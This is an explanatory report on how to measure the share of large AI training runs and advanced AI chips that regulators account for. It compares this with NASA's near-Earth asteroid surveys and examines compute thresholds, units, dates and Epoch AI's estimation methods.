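# Measuring the Share of Large AI Training Runs and Advanced Chips That Is Accounted For

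## Training compute, AI chips and the idea of a coverage target

Compute tracking means recording who trains the largest AI models and where the chips that can train them are. A coverage target is a numerical goal for how complete that record should be. A regulator might aim to register 90% of training runs above a certain size, or an export-control agency might aim to confirm that 95% of exported advanced chips are at the sites their buyers declared. Both targets are fractions, and much of the difficulty is in estimating the denominator, the total number of such runs or chips.

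### Training runs and the chips they need

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train the network, a computer passes a piece of data through it, compares the output with the correct one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast body of text or images. A training run is this whole computation, from the start to the finished model. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time.

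Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The total grows with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of passes over that data. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This total is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

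No single chip can perform that many operations in a useful amount of time. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that analysts use as a reference, can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but in a real run it averages perhaps 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that speed, one H100 would need close to 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 H100s constantly exchanging data, which is why such runs happen in large data centres with heavy power and cooling.

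Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps open databases on AI chips. Its index page, *AI chips*, puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 units, or 2 million H100e. Shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter in units and doubled in computing capacity.

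Few firms can make chips like these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of the case for tracking them. According to the paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (the type of chip the H100 is), the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those figures are now dated, and the TPU shipments suggest that Nvidia's share, at least, can no longer be assumed. The chips were also few in number, making up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of the same work.

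### Why governments want to track both

Governments want to know about large training runs because they have begun to write rules that apply above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until another order revoked it in January 2025.

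The interest in chips comes largely from export controls, which are government rules on which goods may go to which foreign buyers. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, has prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. The ban can fail unnoticed if a buyer in a third country ships the chips on to a Chinese organisation, a practice called diversion.

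Both rest on a more general argument. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone with a copy of data or an algorithm can make another. Sastry and colleagues argue that outsiders can often detect a big cluster because it needs so much power and cooling, that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, that chips have measurable speeds that can be added up, and that a handful of firms control the supply. They describe several ways a government could use this to see more: estimates from public information, compulsory reports of large training jobs, an international chip registry, and privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk had earlier proposed a chip registry and "preregistration" of training runs, and pointed out that manufacturers already tag each chip with a unique number.

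A record of chips cannot replace a record of training runs. Most AI developers rent their chips remotely from cloud companies, so knowing where a data centre is and who owns it reveals little about who is using it or for what. But a register of runs omits any that developers do not declare. To suspect an undeclared run, someone has to notice a large number of chips whose use is unexplained.

There is also a diplomatic reason, which favours accuracy over quantity of information. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles increased political pressure for a bigger American programme. A wrong estimate of a rival's computing power could plausibly create similar pressure.

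The case has weak points, and its proponents concede most of them. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Some specialised models are dangerous at small scale, so even a complete record of large runs would miss some of the risk. Better algorithms make any fixed threshold outdated. A central record of who is training what would attract spies. An owner might also build a data centre underground to hide it, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

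### Coverage as a fraction

Coverage is the number of runs or chips accounted for, divided by all that exist under the same definition:

coverage = (runs or chips accounted for) ÷ (all runs or chips that exist)

The share is meaningful only if the numerator and denominator count chips under the same definition. If the numerator includes every chip that companies have declared, including old models, while the denominator includes only chips under export control, the result can exceed 100%.

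"Accounted for" can mean estimated, reported or verified. A chip or run is *estimated* if outsiders infer that it exists, for example from customs data or satellite images, *reported* if its owner or developer has declared it, and *verified* if it has passed an independent check. Suppose a country has 200,000 advanced chips. Analysts can trace 180,000 of them through import records, owners have declared 150,000, and independent inspectors have verified 30,000. An official could truthfully report coverage of 90%, 75% or 15%, depending on which meaning they chose.

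Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules on training compute in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them rely on figures reported by the developers themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking that the figures were right or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Export controls have a similar gap, because they depend on someone being able to verify who ends up with a chip after the sale but do not provide a means of doing so.

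### The asteroid surveys

Astronomers have worked with coverage targets for nearly thirty years. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose paths bring them within about 45 million kilometres of Earth's orbit. Those more than a kilometre across could cause worldwide damage if they hit. A working group proposed a target for finding them in the Shoemaker Report of June 1995, and NASA had adopted it by mid-1998. *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (Chapman, 1998) gives the target as extending discovery of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km "to 90% completeness within 10 years".

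Progress towards a 90% target depends on the estimated total. In July 1998, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 1998) used an estimate of 2,000 objects. A new census later cut this to between 500 and 1,000. Astronomers knew of 322 at the time, which the project manager Steven Pravdo, in JPL's *Asteroid Population Count Slashed*, called a fairly small fraction of the old total and "a large chunk" of the new one. The revision raised estimated coverage from 16% to between 32% and 64% without any new discoveries.

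NASA met the goal about two years late. Its own history, *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, gives the date as the end of 2010. JPL's *NASA Space Telescope Finds Fewer Asteroids Near Earth* (September 2011) reported that an infrared survey had lowered the estimated total from about 1,000 to 981, of which astronomers had found 911, or 93%.

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids over 1 km and about 50 still to find, which makes coverage roughly 95%. The number found is 37 lower than in 2011, presumably because the asteroids' estimated sizes have changed. Astronomers using visible light calculate an asteroid's diameter from its brightness and an assumed reflectivity. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) describes how one revision of the average reflectivity, from 0.11 to 0.14, reduced the estimated sizes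 of near-Earth objects by at least 10% on average. An asteroid just over 1 km can therefore drop out of the count when it is measured again.

In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder goal of cataloguing, within 15 years, 90% of objects measuring 140 metres or more, "based on statistically predicted populations" (Justia's *2018 US Code*, 2018). The denominator was therefore an estimate. The 140-metre threshold came from a team that NASA had chartered in 2003, according to the House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics' *From Detection to Deflection* (2025). NASA later put the population at about 25,000 and reported that a complete catalogue would remove 99% of the risk to people from asteroids not detected before impact.

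NASA missed the 2020 deadline with coverage still below 50%. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) puts coverage at 24% in September 2014 and about 45% in April 2025. Lack of funding explains much of the shortfall. The National Research Council recorded that in the first five years the administration did not budget for the goal and Congress approved no new funds. In 2022 Congress responded by requiring annual progress reports until NASA reaches 90%. That would take roughly another 22 years at about 500 discoveries a year, the pace NASA once gave for its mostly ground-based telescopes. The agency is counting on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due to launch by June 2028. The goal is to reach 90% within 12 years, which would still be two decades after the deadline.

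Still, the goals worked as goals. Anyone could ask at any date how far along NASA was and get a number. Three features made this possible:

- **A nearly fixed population.** New objects drift in over hundreds of thousands to millions of years, so an asteroid in the catalogue mostly stays there.
- **A size cut-off.** It tied the count to the damage an impact would do and kept out tens of millions of smaller rocks.
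- **An estimate of the total.** Astronomers survey part of the population and scale up, which Amy Mainzer, who led the infrared study, compared to polling a small group to learn about a whole country.

A single public archive also helped. Observers everywhere send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which matches each new sighting against known objects.

The estimate was the least certain of these. The National Research Council warned that judgements of success relied heavily on figures that could be wrong, including the size of the population. Surveys in visible light tend to miss dark asteroids. Objects approaching from the Sun's direction are hard to detect from the ground, and some comets are almost always too far away to see. The council advised continuing the search after the target had been met.

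### Populations that grow and owners who hide

The total number of chips, unlike the number of asteroids, could in principle be calculated from production records instead of estimated by sampling. The chips come from fewer than two dozen factories worldwide, according to Asterisk, and Sastry and colleagues thought it would be very hard to build a secret one anywhere near the state of the art. But the owner of a known factory can still withhold its production figures. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. That share includes Chinese-made chips, whose makers have little reason to share their records with a foreign registry.

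Growth is harder to deal with. Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a single year. At that rate, a registry that covered 90% of capacity and then added nothing would cover about 35% a year later. To stay at 90%, it would have to record 1.6 times as much capacity in that year as in its entire previous history. NASA, by contrast, could have switched off its telescopes for a year with almost no loss of coverage.

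The number of training runs above any fixed compute threshold also grows. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, training compute for notable models had been doubling about every six months, but no publicly known model had passed 10^26 FLOP. Coverage above that threshold would have been undefined, because there were no known runs to count. A run also ends after some weeks or months, leaving a file of parameters, and an inspector who arrives afterwards finds the same chips doing something else.

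People can also hide chips and training runs deliberately. A dark asteroid is hard to see because of its surface, which does not change when astronomers switch to infrared, so a better instrument could correct the earlier estimates. Someone who diverts chips, or would rather not declare a run, can learn how the count works and exploit its weakest points. Scaling up from the visible chips and runs then gives a wrong estimate, because the hidden ones differ from them by design.

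The location of the missing chips also matters. Suppose a country has a million H100s and its registry covers 95% of them. If the other 50,000 are scattered in small lots across universities and storerooms, the gap is mostly a bookkeeping problem, but if they are all in one building, they can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

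## Choosing what to count and the total to divide by

Suppose ten training runs reach a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in one year. Nine use exactly 10^25 FLOP and the tenth uses 5 × 10^26. A regulator registers the nine and misses the tenth. By count, coverage is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. By compute it is much lower:

(9 × 10^25) ÷ (9 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^26) = 9 ÷ 59 ≈ 15%

A regulator who had registered only the largest run would get 10% by count and 85% by compute. All four figures are correct, so whoever sets a coverage target has to state whether it is by count or by compute. The threshold, the date at which a run counts, the territory and the unit for chips can each change the figure by as much.

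### Counting runs or weighting them by compute

Real training runs are almost as unequal in size as the invented ones. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP. Its numerical estimates, available for 25 of them, add up to about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3 accounts for 37% of that total. A register containing the other 24 would have 96% coverage by count and 63% by compute.

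In a projection of future training, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the compute of all models together at about five times that of the largest run. If that is right, a regulator that misses the largest run can reach compute-weighted coverage of at most about 80%, so it would fall short of a 90% target even if it found every other run.

Weighting runs by compute is better for learning about the most capable models, which have tended to come from the largest runs. Counting runs suits a regulator that wants to know how many developers are obeying a rule, because the duty to register applies equally to each run. Counting also requires less information, since the regulator only has to know whether each run exceeds the threshold.

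Weighting by compute requires knowing the size of every run, which outsiders can often estimate only roughly. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if it thinks they are right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. If the size of the large run in the opening example were uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, compute-weighted coverage could be anything from 6% to 35%, while coverage by count would stay at 90%.

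Counts are also sensitive to uncertainty about models near the threshold. Besides the 33 models it counted as above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI identified 22 that it believes used less but could not confidently rule out. A register listing only those 33 would have 100% coverage if Epoch's guesses are right, and 60% if all 22 exceeded the threshold. Reporting the count separately for each size band (10^25 to 10^26, above 10^26) is a reasonable compromise, because a missing very large model is hard to overlook in a small group.

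The size of a run also depends on which operations are counted. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of data (pre-training) and then refine it with further training (post-training), which includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favoured counting pre-training alone. They reported that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Other firms also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would mean measuring the compute again each time.

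The recitals of the EU's AI Act use the broader definition, counting both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also recommends counting everything that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. The choice of definition matters most for models near a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. A model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10% more of post-training exceeds that threshold only if post-training is counted. The study describes developers extending existing models with large-scale post-training, so the gap between the two totals has probably widened since 2024.

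The total also depends on whether refined versions of a model count as new entries. DeepSeek made its R1 model by further training V3, so Epoch AI, which counts only new training runs, treats the two as one entry. A regulator that counted each deployed version would have a larger total.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, is easy to apply. Developers can work out in advance whether a planned run will exceed it, and a regulator can compare coverage from year to year. But there is little agreement on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements and finds that only four specify thresholds. In three of those four, the threshold for licensing or monitoring ranges from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

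The larger problem is that the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024, plus 86 that might be. Thirteen months later, Epoch AI put the number at 324 or more. Larger data centres will also make training runs above higher thresholds more common. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site alone could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

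A relative threshold moves with the frontier. It can cover a set number of the largest models, or every run above some fraction of the largest one. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and one method they discuss sets it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. A relative threshold keeps the workload manageable and the total fairly stable.

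They also list drawbacks. Developers cannot plan around a threshold that may move during a project, leading companies could time their disclosures to shift it, and a model that uses compute more efficiently may fall below it. Epoch's estimates show how abruptly the threshold can move. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest estimate on Epoch's list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3's estimate is 4.6 × 10^26, so its announcement would have raised the threshold ninefold and moved GPT-4 from well above it to well below.

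A model can be judged against the frontier at its release or against today's. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. In April 2025, Epoch AI was still using the top five. A register that held the top five models and none of the next five would have gone from 100% to 50% coverage when the definition changed.

A relative threshold also needs an up-to-date figure for the largest run. When RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters about the chance of a 10^27 FLOP run before June 2027, the largest known run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. A year later Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, although it estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year over the long run. Either the largest runs have stopped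 growing or the public no longer knows their size. In the second case, a threshold based on public estimates is now too low, and the "top tier" includes runs that no longer belong there.

Grok 4 is an awkward reference point for another reason. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

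Any kind of threshold will need revising, and it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given capability then takes less compute. But a regulator may want to raise it if models just above the threshold prove harmless, or if cheaper hardware brings start-ups and universities into scope. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for adjusting it automatically. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates and should serve, if at all, only as a first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely.

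### Forecasts of how many models will cross each line

To forecast the number of models, Epoch AI first projects the largest run in each future year from investment in the chips, the performance each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest run much as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusting for how many come within a factor of ten of it. It draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to publish that year and counts those above each threshold. The forecast covers only "notable" models, which makes little difference near the frontier but leaves out many smaller models.

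The median projection is 10 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in a conservative scenario, where investment levels off once the clusters already under construction are finished, and 528 in an aggressive one, where a trillion-dollar cluster exists by then.

Another forecast starts from the same Epoch data and extends to the end of 2028. It sets out scenarios for how each year's releases will be distributed by training compute, then counts the models above each compute threshold. Its median is 45 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025, 77 at the end of 2026 and 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the interval at the end of 2028 is 45 to 148. Epoch's median path would reach roughly 130 by then, towards the top of that range.

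The same forecast gives a much steadier total for a relative threshold. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run to date, the median is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch's scenarios give reason not to rely on that stability. For 2030, they project 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in the median case, 3 in the conservative case and 56 in the aggressive case.

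The limited counts available fit the projection for the lower threshold quite well. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that about two models a month crossed 10^25 FLOP during 2024. Starting from 33 in mid-2025, the same pace would give 45 by the end of that year, which matches the median projection. This support is weaker than it looks, because there are 22 borderline models, more than the 12 that the extrapolation adds.

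Very few models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, so there is little to compare. Epoch's mid-2025 list has two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it rates the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. Grok 4 brings the total to three. Developers now publish fewer details of their training, so if a public count fell short of the projected 30 models by the start of 2027, it would be hard to tell whether the models didn't exist or outsiders couldn't determine how large they were.

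### Growing totals and raised thresholds

These projections show how coverage can fall while a register improves. Suppose a regulator has registered 36 of the 45 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025, and that the median forecast for 2026 is right. In 2026 the regulator registers 20 more models, but developers release 32. Suppose also that 20 of the 77 models then in existence exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that the regulator has registered 19 of them.

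| Date | Threshold | Models that exist | Models registered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| End of 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 56 | 73% |
| End of 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The register grew by more than half, but coverage fell from 80% to 73%. To stay at 80%, the regulator would have had to identify 26 of the 32 new models. Raising the threshold then lifts coverage to 95% without the regulator learning of any more models, because it removes the group with most of the gaps from the count.

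There may be good reasons for changing a threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one would cover many previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. But the improvement in coverage then comes from the new definition, and readers can only see this if the regulator publishes figures under both thresholds for at least one year, and preferably recalculates the earlier ones.

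Raising the compute threshold shrinks the total less when models are weighted by compute than when each counts equally. On Epoch's mid-2025 list, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would remove 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates but only about half of their combined compute.

The table's totals are cumulative, so the older, better-covered models raise the overall share. Of the models new in 2026, the regulator identified 20 out of 32, or 63%. The annual figure is a better guide to how much of what developers are training now is accounted for.

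### Counting at the start, at the end or at release

A training run may start in one year, finish in the next, and lead to a public model some months after that. The choice of which date to use will matter more as runs get longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs will reach about nine months by around 2027, and it expects that runs longer than that will not make economic sense.

Erben and colleagues describe what a developer knows about a training run's compute at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, it has a rough idea of the number of parameters and the most compute it could use. By the last two weeks before training, it has usually committed the chips and fixed the configuration, so it can estimate total compute with high confidence. It knows the exact amount only when training ends, typically two to six months after it starts.

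One proposal is for the developer to send a first notification when it commits the resources, then fuller reports once training is complete and once the model is final. Counting runs at the start gives a regulator time to act, but their sizes are only planned, and some will fail or stop early. Measured sizes are available if runs are counted at the end, but by then it is too late to influence them.

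Release is the only one of these events that outsiders can normally see, so most public totals depend on it. These totals omit models that developers don't release and count the others late. The delay makes the totals too low, especially when they measure compute. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, the largest run now under way would use about 2.2 times as much as the largest one that ended six months ago.

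Even public lists are not entirely consistent about dates. Epoch AI included Llama 4 Behemoth because Meta had announced it, while noting that it was still being trained.

Counting declared runs by start date and models by release date can produce a meaningless coverage figure. If developers declare 20 runs at the start of training during 2027 and outsiders count 14 releases that year, dividing 20 by 14 gives coverage of 143%. A regulator can avoid this by giving each run an identifier when the developer first declares it and recording whether it was completed, abandoned or released. It can then check how many of the models released in a given year it already had on file.

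This works as long as runs have a beginning. Some developers may move towards continuous training, in which they keep updating the same model without a clear start or finish. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring a developer to give notice when it commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### One country or the world

A national total has practical advantages because a government can demand records from companies within its jurisdiction and has some chance of learning about those that fail to comply. But a high share of a national total may be a much lower share of the world total. According to Epoch AI, US developers account for over half of the models above 10^23 FLOP and Chinese developers for about a quarter. If the American share were 55%, a US register that listed 95% of domestic models and no foreign ones would cover 52% of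 the world's models above that threshold.

"Domestic" also needs a definition. It could refer to where the developer has its headquarters, where the data centre is, or where the developer sells the model. If an American company trains a model in a European data centre and sells it only in Asia, the run is American under the first definition, European under the second and Asian under the third. The choice matters particularly for the European Union, because its rules apply to models on the EU market, while about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. A complete register of runs inside the EU could still omit most of the models that Europeans use.

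Most of the arguments for tracking apply to the whole world, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it was trained abroad. But nobody has the authority to collect a world total, so part of the denominator has to come from outside estimates. It is therefore sensible to publish both a national figure, to measure the regulator's performance, and a world figure, with its wider margin of error, to measure how much remains unseen.

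### Chips, computing capacity or sites

Counting chips suits a chip registry because an inspector can check each chip against the list, but it gives slow and fast chips the same weight. Nvidia's A100, from the generation before the H100, has roughly 0.3 times the H100's peak speed, while the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100 equivalents each. If a country has 90,000 A100s and 10,000 of those TPUs, and its registry lists only the A100s, the registry covers 90% of the chips but about 52% of the computing capacity.

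H100-equivalents correct for this and are the natural unit for measuring how large a training run someone could carry out. But the conversion depends on what the analyst chooses to compare. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and other chips do not all gain by the same factor. The conversion also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A registry that was slow to add the newest chips would therefore account for a smaller share of agent capacity than of raw computing capacity.

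Electrical power is another possible unit, and companies sometimes disclose it when they will not disclose chip numbers. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, just under a tenfold increase. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100-equivalents and found an increase from 103,000 to 1.7 million, or about seventeenfold. Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Measuring coverage by power therefore gives old, inefficient hardware too much weight.

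Counting sites can overstate how much capacity has been inspected, though an inspectorate may prefer it because inspectors are sent to buildings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre in China at 7% of that of Colossus 2, one of the largest in the world. If a country had Colossus 2 and nine sites the size of Horinger, an agency that had visited only the nine smaller sites would have covered 90% of sites but 39% of capacity.

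Measuring coverage also requires a minimum site size. Among the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, one would regulate computing clusters starting at 16 H100s, another at 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), and a third at 10^18 (about 1,000). A lower minimum adds many small server rooms to the total, which can sharply reduce the share of sites accounted for while barely changing the share of computing capacity accounted for.

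## Counting publicly documented training runs

Nobody has a complete list of the world's large training runs. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's database of AI models, which anyone can download and which Stanford University's annual AI Index also uses. It held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and 3,731 at a later count. A regulator calculating the share of training runs that is accounted for will probably start with this database for the total, and the result will depend on how models get into the database and where their compute figures come from.

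### How a model enters the database

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the part of the documentation that covers new entries, sets three conditions for adding a model. Reliable documentation must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must have a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. The documentation doesn't have to come from the developer. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, has no paper of its own but qualifies because other sources confirm that it existed.

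Epoch marks a model as "notable" if it has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, advanced the state of the art, or was historically significant. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than both $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Staff can add others at their discretion. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, 1,128 of the 3,731 models (30%) are notable.

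Two more subsets depend on compute. The large-scale subset has 521 entries for models that were, or may have been, trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. The frontier subset has 138 entries. *Records* still gives the older top-five definition for it, while Epoch AI uses the top ten elsewhere, so a user has to check which rule produced the label. The large-scale subset is the most useful of the three for a coverage target because its compute threshold is fixed and a model doesn't need to be famous to be included.

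Epoch AI finds new models by following news, company announcements and benchmark results, and by running an automated web search every week. Major models should appear within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months.

The search for models above 10^25 FLOP was more thorough. Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and looked briefly at other developers. It then searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to have passed the threshold, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch judged them by user preferences and by how much hardware the developer had.

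This method would probably find a large language model that its developer had released to the public, but it is less reliable for other models. Of the 3,545 models Epoch AI listed in June 2026, 1,801 were language models from 2018 or later and 536 were vision models from the same period. Epoch AI thinks its coverage of more specialised fields, such as audio generation, is probably worse.

Because models are added late, the count for the latest year also tends to be too low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a snapshot of the database from 12 February 2026, which had 95 notable models for 2025, against 98 for 2024 and 119 for 2023. It warns that totals for past years change between editions because Epoch keeps adding models, so some of the apparent decline may disappear. A regulator that divided its own list of 2025 runs by a total taken that February would get too high a share,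 which would then fall as Epoch added more 2025 models.

Changes to the criteria can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists three updates. Epoch redefined its confidence labels as 90% intervals in June 2024, clarified the frontier criterion in May 2025, and extended the documentation from notable models to all models in July 2025. The documentation puts the citation threshold at 5,000 and the website's FAQ puts it at 1,000, but the log has no entry for the threshold. The difference matters little for the largest models, which qualify on cost anyway, but it could noticeably change a count of all notable models. Anyone tracking coverage over several years should keep a dated copy of the data and apply one rule to every year.

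### Working out how much compute a run used

Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models, or 38%, have a figure for training compute. Sometimes the developer published the figure. Otherwise Epoch estimates it, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the two main methods. Meta's Llama 2-70B, a 2023 language model, is documented well enough to try both.

**Counting operations.** This method applies the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token: two to pass the token through the network and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once on 2 trillion tokens:

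6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

**Chips, time and utilisation.** Meta reported that the model took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves, here taken as 40%:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The results differ by about 9%. Epoch prefers the first method when it has enough information, because developers almost never publish utilisation. The database lists it for only 63 models. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% utilisation, which would put the second estimate for Llama 2-70B between 5.8 × 10^23 and 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

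Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so an operation count that includes all of them will be too high. The count also depends on the number of passes over the data. Epoch labels its Llama 2-70B entry "confident", which formally allows for an error of a factor of 3 either way. For the operation count, that is a range of 2.8 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The real error is probably much smaller, because the parameters, data and chip-hours are all published.

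The range of possible estimates widens quickly when details are missing. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image-generation model, OpenAI gave only a rough figure of 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch had to assume both the number format and a utilisation of 30% to estimate 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. MedBERT's developers used one chip for a week but didn't report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Those two missing details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

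If a developer publishes neither set of details, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models whose compute is known and estimating them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the method gave 4.6 × 10^24.

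An error of a factor of 2.2 can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could easily have used 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. The errors also don't all cancel out. Developers keep finding ways to get the same score from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the training compute of newer ones. Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute for that reason. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would predict. These include some of the most capable models on the list, and their developers publish little that would support either of the other methods.

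### What leading developers disclose

The basis for each estimate on Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP shows how rarely the number comes from the developer.

| Basis of the estimate | Models | Share of total estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reported the total | 1 | 1% |
| Parameters and amount of training data | 7 | 13% |
| Hardware, cost, benchmark scores or comparison with other models | 17 | 86% |
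| No numerical estimate | 8 | not known |

The only total reported directly by a developer is the start-up Inflection's figure of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. Developer-disclosed totals therefore cover 3% of runs (1 of 33) and less than 1% of compute. Inflection said its next model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's total. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

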